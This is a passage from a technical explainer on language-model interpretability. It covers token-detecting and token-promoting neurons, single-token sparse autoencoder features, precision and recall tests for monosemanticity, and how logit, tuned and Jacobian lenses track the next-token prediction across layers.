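The clearest cases of a neuron that fires on one token and promotes another come from models designed to make neurons easier to interpret. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) replaced the usual activation function with x · softmax(x), where the softmax runs across the neurons of a layer. Strongly active neurons then suppress weaker ones, so inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become activations of about (2, 0, 2, 0).

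In these models, the word "stragglers" consists of the tokens "st", "rag" and "glers". One neuron in the last layer fires on "st" and promotes "rag". Another late neuron fires on "n" and promotes "app", which helps the model write "nappies" as "n", "app" and "ies". Elhage and colleagues call this retokenization. They think the model represents the whole word internally and these neurons help turn it back into tokens, which the model has to output one at a time.

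Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the first neuron would call it an "st" neuron, while its output weights alone would suggest the label "rag". The label "st" is also too broad, because many words contain this token and "rag" is the wrong continuation for most of them. The neuron is therefore useful only if it also depends on the context. Elhage and colleagues compare such a neuron to an extra item in the output vocabulary that is available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. OPT's "weather" detector also fires on one token and promotes others, but it does so on nearly every occurrence of "weather".

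It isn't clear how common retokenization neurons are in ordinary models. Elhage and colleagues found them through informal exploration, not a systematic search. They couldn't find most of the features they describe until they changed the activation function, and they warn that this change may make some features easier to see by hiding others.

### Output neurons in gated models

Some neurons in gated models also have output weights close to the direction of a single token. A simple score for this is the neuron's largest absolute logit effect. In layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, whose layers run from 0 to 15, four of the first 20 neurons each align with variants of one token ("coming", "St", "det" or "for") and score between 0.19 and 0.31. A fifth aligns with word endings such as "es" and "ths" and scores 0.16. The other 15 score at most 0.11, mostly on tokens unrelated to each other.

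Even a random vector has a best-matching token, and with Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, its best match would typically score more than four standard deviations from zero. A low score therefore means little, but layer 13 has a long tail of much higher scores. Most of the model's strongly aligned neurons are in the later layers, as in GPT-2. The score leaves out the sign, so it doesn't show whether a neuron raises or lowers its token's logit, and a gated neuron may do both.

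Gerstner and Schütze applied the kurtosis test to all 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. They found 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, together about 0.5% of the total and mostly in the final layers. They also labelled 1,000 neurons as partition neurons, a number they had fixed in advance.

The 0.5% covers only extreme cases. Gerstner and Schütze required a kurtosis of about 234, or 231 above that of a bell curve. A neuron that raised 50 out of 10,000 tokens equally would have a kurtosis of only 198 and would not be counted. The split between prediction and suppression is also uncertain, because the same output weights raise or lower tokens depending on the sign of the activation. The researchers guessed each neuron's usual sign from its two sets of input weights and acknowledged that this guess isn't very reliable.

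They also sorted all of OLMo's neurons by how the output weights, w_out, relate to the two sets of input weights, w_in and w_gate. They treated a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a clear relation, which gave six classes. The sign matters only for the cosine between w_in and w_out, because reversing both of these leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but reverses the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out.

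| Class | w_out and w_in | w_out and w_gate | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Prediction or suppression neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | related | 260 | 21 |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | 122,347 | 62 |
| Depletion | opposite | related | 847 | 187 |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | 12,483 | 88 |
| Proportional change | unrelated | related | 23,942 | 342 |
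| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 192,377 | 1,029 |

If a neuron's w_in and w_out both represent "review" and its w_gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, it is a conditional enrichment neuron. When a verb is likely, it strengthens the hidden state's evidence for or against "review". If w_gate and w_out represent "review" and w_in detects that a verb is likely, the neuron is a proportional change neuron. When the hidden state contains evidence for "review", this neuron raises the score of "review" further if a verb is likely and lowers it if a verb is unlikely.

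Conditional enrichment neurons make up more than a third of OLMo's neurons but less than 4% of its prediction and suppression neurons. Most neurons with a narrow effect on the output therefore don't simply amplify a direction they detect. About 60% of the prediction and suppression neurons have orthogonal output. One of these, in layer 29, promotes "there" when the hidden state leans toward words like "here" and "therein", and it fires most strongly after "here or". Although these words are closely related in meaning, the neuron's output weights count as unrelated to its input weights, because the cosines of w_out with w_in and w_gate are about 0.07 and −0.41, both within the cut-off of ±0.5.

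Depletion neurons are rare, but 22% of them are prediction or suppression neurons, compared with 0.5% of all neurons. Despite their name, they can promote a token that the hidden state points away from. For example, a conditional depletion neuron in layer 29 fires when the hidden state points toward "today" or "nowadays" and away from "these". It then promotes "these", which makes sense because the text could continue with "these days". Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from neurons with unusually clear output effects, so a typical neuron is probably harder to explain.

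### How often one neuron decides

On the apple prompt, neuron 892 accounts for about half of the preference for "an". To predict years, GPT-2 seems instead to use many prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues propose that such neurons form an ensemble whose errors partly cancel, an explanation they also considered for near-duplicate unigram neurons. If nine neurons made independent errors of equal size, the error of their average would be a third as large. The researchers infer the ensemble from the number of neurons with similar outputs and from when those neurons fire, but they didn't measure whether the errors are independent.

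Removing neurons one at a time shows more directly how much each matters. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, did this for the last MLP of several Pythia and GPT-2 models. They replaced a neuron's activation n with its average n̄, which changes the final hidden state from x to

x + (n̄ − n) · w_out

They then measured how much the loss on the next token changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They included only correctly spelled English words from the rarer half of the vocabulary.

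About 1.7% of the neurons had an especially large effect, another 11% or so had smaller effects that declined steadily, and the remaining 87% had very little effect. In Pythia-410M, whose last MLP has 4,096 neurons, 1.7% would be about 70 neurons. Some of the influential neurons raise the probability of rare words and others lower it.

Liu and colleagues call these rare-token neurons, but their ranking leaves out common tokens, so a neuron that affects every prediction would also rank highly. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the neurons specialise in rare tokens. It also covers many tokens at once, so it can't show whether each neuron affects one token or many.

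Liu and colleagues also claim that the influential neurons fire together. They report an average cosine of 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same group, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations they report for groups of 50 such neurons in five models range from only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large they are no higher than for random neurons. Both results could be correct, because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation and cosine doesn't. Two neurons that are always active at about the same level have a cosine near 1, even if their small fluctuations are unrelated. If the influential neurons behave this way, their high cosine isn't good evidence that they work together.

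Removing a single late neuron from GPT-2 Small can make almost no difference. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined the 3,072 neurons of the model's last MLP on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

Balogh singled out 20 neurons that are often active when the model is unsure what comes next. Five of them nearly always fire together and push the prediction toward very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. In these situations they account for 54% of the length of the MLP's output, but setting all five to zero raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Zeroing ten others, which mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates, raised it by 1.3%. Zeroing all 20 raised it by 2.1%, from 31.8 to 32.4. One of the five indicates so reliably when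 the group is active that he built his description of the layer around it, but zeroing it alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

These contributions can offset each other, as in the factual prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the". Before the last MLP, the top prediction from the hidden state is already "moon". Adding the output of the five neurons changes it to "the", and adding the rest of the layer's output changes it back to "moon". Ten of the 12 prompts that Balogh examined this way followed the same pattern.

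Balogh describes seven other neurons that fire on 79% to 91% of all tokens. These neurons are not selective, but their high firing rates alone don't make them unusual, because he counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above 0.1 or below −0.1. GELU turns inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25 into activations below −0.1, so many weakly negative inputs count as firing. A neuron whose inputs followed a standard normal distribution would fire on about 77% of tokens by this rule.

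A neuron could have a small average effect like these and still strongly affect the prediction of one particular token. "An" made up about 0.12% of the text in the GPT-2 Large experiment. If removing neuron 892 halved the probability of "an" every time it was the correct next token, the loss at those positions would rise by 0.69. The average loss over the whole text would rise by only 0.0008, and perplexity by less than 0.1%.

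## How to tell whether a unit really responds to one token

Calling a neuron a "river" neuron is a claim about every text the model might read, but the evidence is often only a few snippets on which the neuron fires most strongly. Measuring precision and recall tests the claim more fully. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on "river", and recall is the share of occurrences of "river" on which it fires. Voita and colleagues used a 95% test on OPT that requires both, but many studies examine only the strongest activations.

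### Pure at the top, mixed below

Suppose "river" occurs 500 times in a million tokens, and a neuron fires 4,000 times:

| Activation | On "river" | On other tokens | Share on "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 0 to 2 | 40 | 3,150 | 1% |
| All | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |

The 60 strongest activations all fall on "river", but over the whole range precision is only 10%, with a recall of 80%. Counting only activations above 4 raises precision to 84% but lowers recall to 52%, and above 6 recall is just 12%. The weak activations also affect the model. If the averages in the four bands are 7, 5, 3 and 1, tokens other than "river" account for 72% of what the neuron adds to the hidden states.

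This neuron would have passed the test in the SoLU study. Evaluators spent a minute or two on about 20 snippets per neuron and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. About 35% of neurons in ordinary models passed, compared with about 60% in SoLU models of up to 40 layers. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper, saying they had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at high activations would usually have a single meaning overall, but further experiments had made them less optimistic. The evaluators also rarely saw cases where a neuron failed to fire on its supposed trigger, so they could easily miss low recall.

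One neuron in the study responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. SoLU models apply an extra LayerNorm to the activations before the output weights. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples from before and after this step by whether they fitted the description. Weak activations were much more often unrelated to "left" or "right" after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but a small calculation makes the result plausible. In a layer with four neurons, SoLU turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the first neuron is ten times as active in the first case. After LayerNorm, its two values are 1.73 and 1. The rest of the model receives these normalised values, in which weak and possibly unrelated activations are relatively much larger.

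Many of the same researchers later examined the full range of activations, as the caveat notes, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

### Other texts and other contexts

Even the full range of activations can mislead if all the text is of one kind. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, an older Google model, on four collections of sentences. The paper's "neurons" are not MLP neurons but the 768 coordinates of the final hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. On novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a bag or a pocket.

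Pairs of annotators looked at ten top sentences at a time. Both saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. But they also saw one for 82% of random directions, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often similar, whether or not the direction itself means anything.

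Single tokens are easier to check than themes because a program can count them. The researchers split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track a token in all four collections, but more than nine in ten of the relationships found in one collection failed in at least one other.

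These results don't carry over directly to MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The coordinates of a hidden state aren't singled out in this way, so there is little reason to expect them to mean more than random directions do. Both kinds of unit still need to be tested on varied text.

A unit should also be tested on the token's other uses. Elhage and colleagues found three early neurons that fire on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. On German text alone, the first might look like a perfect detector of the token, but English text would show that it ignores the verb "die". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features respond to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". Removing the first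 feature lowers the score of "s" more than that of any other token, so it probably represents an apostrophe that precedes "s".

A researcher needs to decide in advance which variants of a token count as correct triggers, such as whether "rivers" counts for the "river" neuron. Otherwise, the researcher can bring any neuron's precision to 100% by adding every token that activates it to the list. One safeguard is to fix the list using one part of the text and measure precision and recall on another.

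### Counting single-token features

*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* looks for the same kind of selectivity in 3.5 million sparse autoencoder features from five models. Features for one token and its variants were concentrated in layer 0, the first layer, and were rarer in larger models. They were also about 46 times as common in layer 0 with GemmaScope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma models, as with LlamaScope, a similar set for Llama models. The two sets differ in training method, since GemmaScope learns a threshold for each feature and switches the feature off below it, while LlamaScope keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

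Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, give a more detailed account based on 3.9 million features in six models. Their main test uses a feature's 20 top activating tokens and sets three conditions:

- The strongest activation v₁ must exceed the second, v₂, by enough that (v₁ − v₂)/v₁ is at least 0.3, as with activations of 10 and 7.
- One word and its variants must fill at least 60% of the 20 places.
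- The token must begin with a space, which excludes fragments from inside words.

This test has the weakness of all top-example tests, and it doesn't measure recall. Its results also depend heavily on the third condition. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features meet the first two conditions, but only 364 meet all three. Cho and colleagues report these 364 as 1.48% of features, but they divide the total from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. The share of all 294,912 features is 0.12%.

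Of the 364 features, 331 are in layer 0. These autoencoders take the hidden state as input, and at this depth it still consists largely of the token's embedding. A feature for "river" there confirms that the hidden state contains "river" but doesn't show that any neuron detects the word. In Gemma-2-2B, single-token features are spread over many layers, but those layer counts come from a different test.

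The share of single-token features falls with scale, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. In OPT, by contrast, larger models had more token-detecting neurons. One possible reason for the fall is that both Gemma models have 16,384 features per layer but the larger one has longer hidden states, so its autoencoders are relatively narrower. In GPT-2 Small, the share grew roughly with the 0.3 power of relative width. At that rate, the difference in width would lower Gemma's share only from 0.47% to about 0.41%, so most of the drop to 0.14% must have another cause.

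Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the 46-fold difference they found between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B can't be attributed to the autoencoders alone, because the models also have different tokenizers and training data. The test also contributes to the difference, because it relies on activation values, and a conversion after training altered those values in the LlamaScope autoencoders. A second test doesn't use activations and instead looks for features whose output direction is much closer to one token's embedding than to any other token's. It found 2,872 single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.27% of the total, where the first test had found almost none. Each was active on its token at least once in a sample of text.

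The second test can never select more than about 1% of the features, because a feature passes only if its preference for one token is among the strongest 1% in its layer. In six of eight types of autoencoder trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, between 0.92% and 0.99% of features passed. Similar numbers are to be expected with such a limit, but Cho and colleagues take them to mean that the count hardly depends on the activation function.

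The number of token features depends on the autoencoder as well as the language model. An ordinary autoencoder has to use some of its features to rebuild the part of the hidden state that depends only on the current token. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) proposes adding a table with a learned vector for each token, which supplies that part instead. To count the remaining token features, the researchers ran each token through the model with only a start marker before it. In the modified autoencoders, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token. The researchers suspect that ordinary autoencoders learn so many token features because their training data are very unbalanced.

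### What removing a feature shows

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the output. Whenever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state and measured how much its token's score as the next token changed. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random features of similar strength. The effects were small. In Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was at most 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers, which reduces the token's odds by up to 2%, and about 0.2 in the last quarter, which reduces them by roughly 20%.

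However, this tests whether a feature promotes a token, not whether it detects one. The researchers had selected the features because their directions resemble token embeddings. In a model with tied embeddings, subtracting the direction of "river" directly lowers the score of "river", regardless of what activated the feature. The researchers still found a significant difference in eight of nine cases when they compared these features with others whose directions were similarly close to an embedding, so this direct effect can't be the whole explanation. A test of detection would measure how removing the feature changes the model's predictions after it reads the token. For example, removing a "weather" detector should make "patterns" less likely after "weather".

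### Token features in untrained networks

A feature can pass tests of selectivity without reflecting anything the language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. They replaced all the weights in some versions and kept the trained embeddings in one. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so "river" never had the same embedding twice.

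They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and had a language model write an explanation of each. The language model then used only the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. That fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues in *Towards Monosemanticity* that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

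It makes sense that random networks do so well, because even a random embedding gives each token a fixed vector. The random layers that follow treat the same vector in the same way, so occurrences of one token tend to stay close together, and the autoencoder can assign features to individual tokens. In the control, tokens have no consistent vector.

To see whether the features differed in kind, Heap and colleagues calculated how a feature's total activation divides among tokens. If p is each token's share, the entropy is

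H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H of a feature's activation across tokens, using base-2 logarithms, is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in models with random weights, where it was generally lower and features stayed close to single tokens. Because an autoencoder finds token features even in untrained networks, they are poor evidence of learned structure, especially in early layers. The growing share of features that respond to more than one token across layers is better evidence.

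Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with a randomised network and measuring how abstract the features are. They regard entropy as only an indirect measure. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They tested only one model family, and they also calculated entropy from the strongest examples.

The same argument is weaker for neurons. An autoencoder trained on an untrained transformer still learns to separate tokens, but the transformer's own neurons keep their random weights. With random input weights and no offset, a ReLU neuron should fire on roughly half the vocabulary and fail the 95% test badly. OPT's token-detecting neurons therefore probably result from training, and checking this by running the test on an untrained copy would take little compute.

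### Whether single neurons are the right units

Another control is to check whether the same neurons reappear when a model is retrained. In the retrained models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, only 1% to 5% of neurons, depending on the model, were universal, meaning that they had a close counterpart in the other versions. If most neurons don't reappear, their individual roles may be accidents of training, and directions that run across many neurons may be better units. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* gives further evidence for this view. In a one-layer model, a single neuron accounted well for only 4% of autoencoder features, two to ten neurons accounted well for another 4%, and the remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

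But a neuron can be selective without being universal. Suppose a neuron in one model fires equally on five equally common variants of a word, while a retrained model has a separate neuron for each variant. The correlation between the first neuron and each of those five is about 1/√5, or 0.45, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues used. All six neurons respond selectively to the word or one of its variants, but none would count as universal based on these correlations.

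*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defends neurons on different grounds. Its researchers looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences, then replaced the activations of all neurons outside the top group with averages. On 40 further pairs, they measured

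faithfulness = (d_group − d_none) / (d_all − d_none)

where d is the difference in score between the right and wrong verb forms with only the chosen group, no neurons or all neurons working normally. If these differences are 3.8, 0 and 4, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and disabling them removed nearly all of the preference for the right verb. Autoencoder features did no better for the same number of units. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which requires about 100 times as many units as using the neurons' activations. Closing the remaining gap required a better method of estimating influence.

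They then traced how the model's chat version names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted the 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state.

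These experiments show that a few neurons can control a particular answer, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning in all texts. The evaluation sentences follow the same templates as those used to choose the neurons, and a neuron that matters for verb agreement may do something else in a recipe or a computer program. Among the 23 neurons described, one in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described by words ending in "un". Both help produce the right answer here, but judging by their descriptions, neither would pass a test of precision for "Dallas" or "Austin".

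## How hidden states approach the next token from layer to layer

The hidden state starts as the embedding of the current token, and after the last layer the model uses the whole vector, not single neurons, to predict the next token. How early this prediction forms is hard to determine, because researchers have to translate the hidden states of the layers in between into tokens, and different methods give different answers.

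### What training demands of the final hidden state

Training lowers the model's loss, −log p(next token). Let h be the final hidden state after normalisation and w_x the row of the unembedding matrix for token x, so that the logit of x is w_x · h. The loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

w_next − Σ p(x) w_x

The gradient of the correct next token's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state is that token's row of the unembedding matrix, minus the average of all rows weighted by the model's current probabilities. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that next-token training is therefore a form of contrastive learning, which pulls the final hidden state toward the correct token's row and pushes it away from the other rows.

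Usually more than one token could come next. If "cat" and "dog" each follow a certain text half the time, training pulls h toward both rows, and the pulls cancel once the model gives each token a probability of 50%. In the earlier toy model, with rows (3, 0) for "cat", (1, 1) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "the", the vector (2, 4) gives almost exactly these probabilities, with logits of 6, 6 and −2. It points along neither row, and its cosine is 0.45 with "cat" and 0.95 with "dog", although the two tokens are equally likely. Training thus moves the final hidden state toward a vector that produces the right probabilities, and that vector need not resemble the vector of a single token.

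Texts with different meanings can lead to similar probabilities for the next token. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both continue with "done". The final hidden states just before that word may be close together even though the sentences have little in common. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the next token from different parts of a model. It was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate with hidden states than with averages of the value vectors, which attention heads copy between positions.

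The formula doesn't reward resemblance to the current token unless that token also comes next. In a model trained with a different objective, the hidden state can stop resembling the current token without coming to resemble a next token. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) followed the word "ashamed" through a 12-layer BERT model that classifies film reviews. At each layer, they listed the tokens whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to the hidden state. "Ashamed" ranked first up to layer 9, and a separator token ranked first from layer 10 on. By layer 12, the next-highest tokens were unrelated ones such as "2005" and "courses".

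The loss applies directly to only the final hidden state. Hidden states from earlier layers also affect later positions through attention. No attention step follows the last layer, so the final hidden state affects only the prediction of the next token. The loss therefore measures how good the final prediction is, but does not directly constrain how much of it is in place at layer 10 or layer 30.

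### Measures of progress

Most studies convert the hidden state at each layer into a probability for every token, using one of the lenses described below. They then compare this reading, q, with the model's final output, p. Common measures are:

- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x)), which is zero when the two agree and large when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours.
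- The entropy of the reading, −Σ q(x) log q(x), which is low when q favours a few tokens strongly.
- The rank in q of the eventual token, the one that comes first in p.
- The cosine between the hidden state and the eventual token's row of W_U, which doesn't require a lens.

Suppose the final output favours "cat", and two earlier layers give these readings:

| | cat | dog | the | Entropy | Divergence from output | Rank of "cat" |
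|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
| Reading A | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.56 bits | 0.50 bits | 1 |
| Reading B | 15% | 80% | 5% | 0.88 bits | 1.57 bits | 2 |

Reading B has the same entropy as the output but favours the wrong token, so low entropy shows that a reading is confident, not that it is close to the output. By rank, reading A already matches the output, although it gives "cat" only slightly more probability than "dog". In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the eventual token can also rise from 50,000th place to 50th while its probability stays close to zero.

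The divergence reflects both confidence and correctness, but it can't distinguish a hidden state that lacks the prediction from one that contains it in a form the lens can't decode. The cosine is affected by parts of the hidden state that have no effect on the logits. It also ignores the length of each token's row, which is why the vector (2, 4) seems much closer to "dog" than to "cat".

With the simplest lens, the reading at the last layer is the model's output, so the divergence between the two is zero there by definition. Since the readings must converge on the output by the last layer, the only empirical finding is the layers at which this happens.

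### Three lenses

The logit lens treats every layer as if it were the last. If h_l is the hidden state after layer l, the reading is

softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It needs no training, but it relies on all layers storing information in the same directions as the last. Suppose that the hidden state is (0, 1) halfway through the toy model, and that later layers add twice the second entry to the first and then set the second to zero. The final hidden state is then (2, 0), which gives "cat" a probability of 96%. But the logit lens, applied to (0, 1), gives "dog" a probability of 67%. The information that leads to "cat" is already in the hidden state, but in a direction that the unembedding associates with "dog".

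The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a trained translation for each layer:

softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l and the offset b_l are chosen to minimise the divergence from the model's final output over many texts. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also adds a matrix, but it derives this matrix from cause and effect inside the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

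J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l))

The derivative measures how much a small change to the hidden state at position t would change the final hidden state at position t′. The average covers 1,000 texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. J_l therefore stands in for the remaining layers, and setting it to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In the toy model, J_l turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), and the J-lens correctly gives "cat". Suppose instead that the later layers make this change in only half of all contexts and leave the state unchanged in the rest. The average Jacobian then turns (0, 1) into (1, 0.5), for which "cat" still has the highest score. The J-lens therefore gives "cat" even in contexts where the model outputs "dog". It gives the words that a hidden state tends to make more likely across many contexts, which may differ from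 the next word in a particular context.

The article *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, the lower layers give tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and leads from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" become prominent at layer 25. "Spider" is a poor continuation of "has", so even the logit lens can show more than candidates for the next token.

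### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the tuned lens shows the answer early and misses the intermediate steps. They mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced layers numbered from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. One of their prompts has the answer "red", with "Mars" as an intermediate step. The J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens produced "red" from layer 38 onward.

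They then built six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps and checked how often each lens ranked the step among its top tokens. The J-lens did best on all six. The tuned lens did worst overall, and it almost never ranked the step among its top tokens on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. To test whether the lens directions affect the model's output, they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate step from the hidden states. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

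These tests favour the J-lens, because the intermediate step always differs from the output that the tuned lens learns to predict. When the researchers measured agreement with the output instead, the tuned lens was best at every depth. The J-lens was worst, and through most of the network it diverged from the output even more than the logit lens did.

The criticism still matters for anyone who uses the tuned lens to find the layer where a prediction forms, because the trained map A_l can perform a step that the model hasn't yet performed. If a hidden state that contains "Mars" often leads to "red", A_l can learn to turn one into the other. When the tuned lens then outputs "red" at layer 38, a linear map can predict "red" from that layer, but the model may not have computed it yet.

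In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and removing its offset made its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's better predictions at these layers didn't come from anything in the hidden state.

The J-lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of a model, where its readings are mostly noise. This could mean that those layers hold nothing expressible in words or that the lens fails to detect what they hold. The lens also has only one direction per token, so it can show a word split into several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", only as a fragment, "phot". Finally, it relies on a linear average, which may poorly approximate what many non-linear layers do with a particular text.

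### Removing and swapping layers

Experiments that change the model itself avoid some of these problems. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and, separately, swapped neighbouring layers. Without further training, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of varied text. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

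The first layer was an exception, because deleting it or moving it to second place made the output extremely uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. This view fits the Pythia models particularly well, because their attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Swapping the last two layers also severely disrupted Pythia's predictions, while GPT-2's mostly stayed the same.

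If most layers add a small correction to a shared running sum, a model should still work when any one of them is removed, and the order of neighbouring layers should matter little. The results are consistent with this. They don't show that each correction brings the hidden state closer to the next token, since later layers may also compensate for a missing one.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

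| Stage | What the layers seem to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the model can't do without the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning and facts | Simple classifiers extract more and more information from the hidden state, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the output |
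| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | The divergence from the output falls as prediction neurons become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove outdated information and adjust confidence | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs add large vectors |

Measured with the logit lens, the models' hidden states moved very little toward the final output in about the first half of the layers. They then moved closer to it as the number of prediction neurons rose. These neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, but the hidden states kept approaching the output after that, in some models faster than before.

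Confidence didn't always rise as the hidden state approached the next token. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the reading increased in the final layers, which suggests that these layers temper overconfident predictions. A study that measured progress by entropy alone would wrongly conclude that the hidden state was moving away from the next token in those layers.

The proposed stages are averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues say the boundaries are fuzzy, several stages can overlap, and particular kinds of token may be processed differently. The claim that little happens before mid-depth is less certain than the deletion results, because it relies on the logit lens in layers where the lens often fails. In the toy model, the logit lens showed no progress toward "cat" when the later layers needed only a fixed linear step to reach it.

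### A change around the middle

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar break in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, partly with methods that don't translate hidden states into tokens. They first compared each layer's output with the hidden state it is added to. Around the middle of the network, the outputs became much smaller relative to the hidden state, and only the last few layers made larger changes again. Through much of the first half, the outputs pointed partly against the hidden state, as if to erase something, but from the middle on they mostly pointed in the same direction.

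The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the output of each later layer:

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

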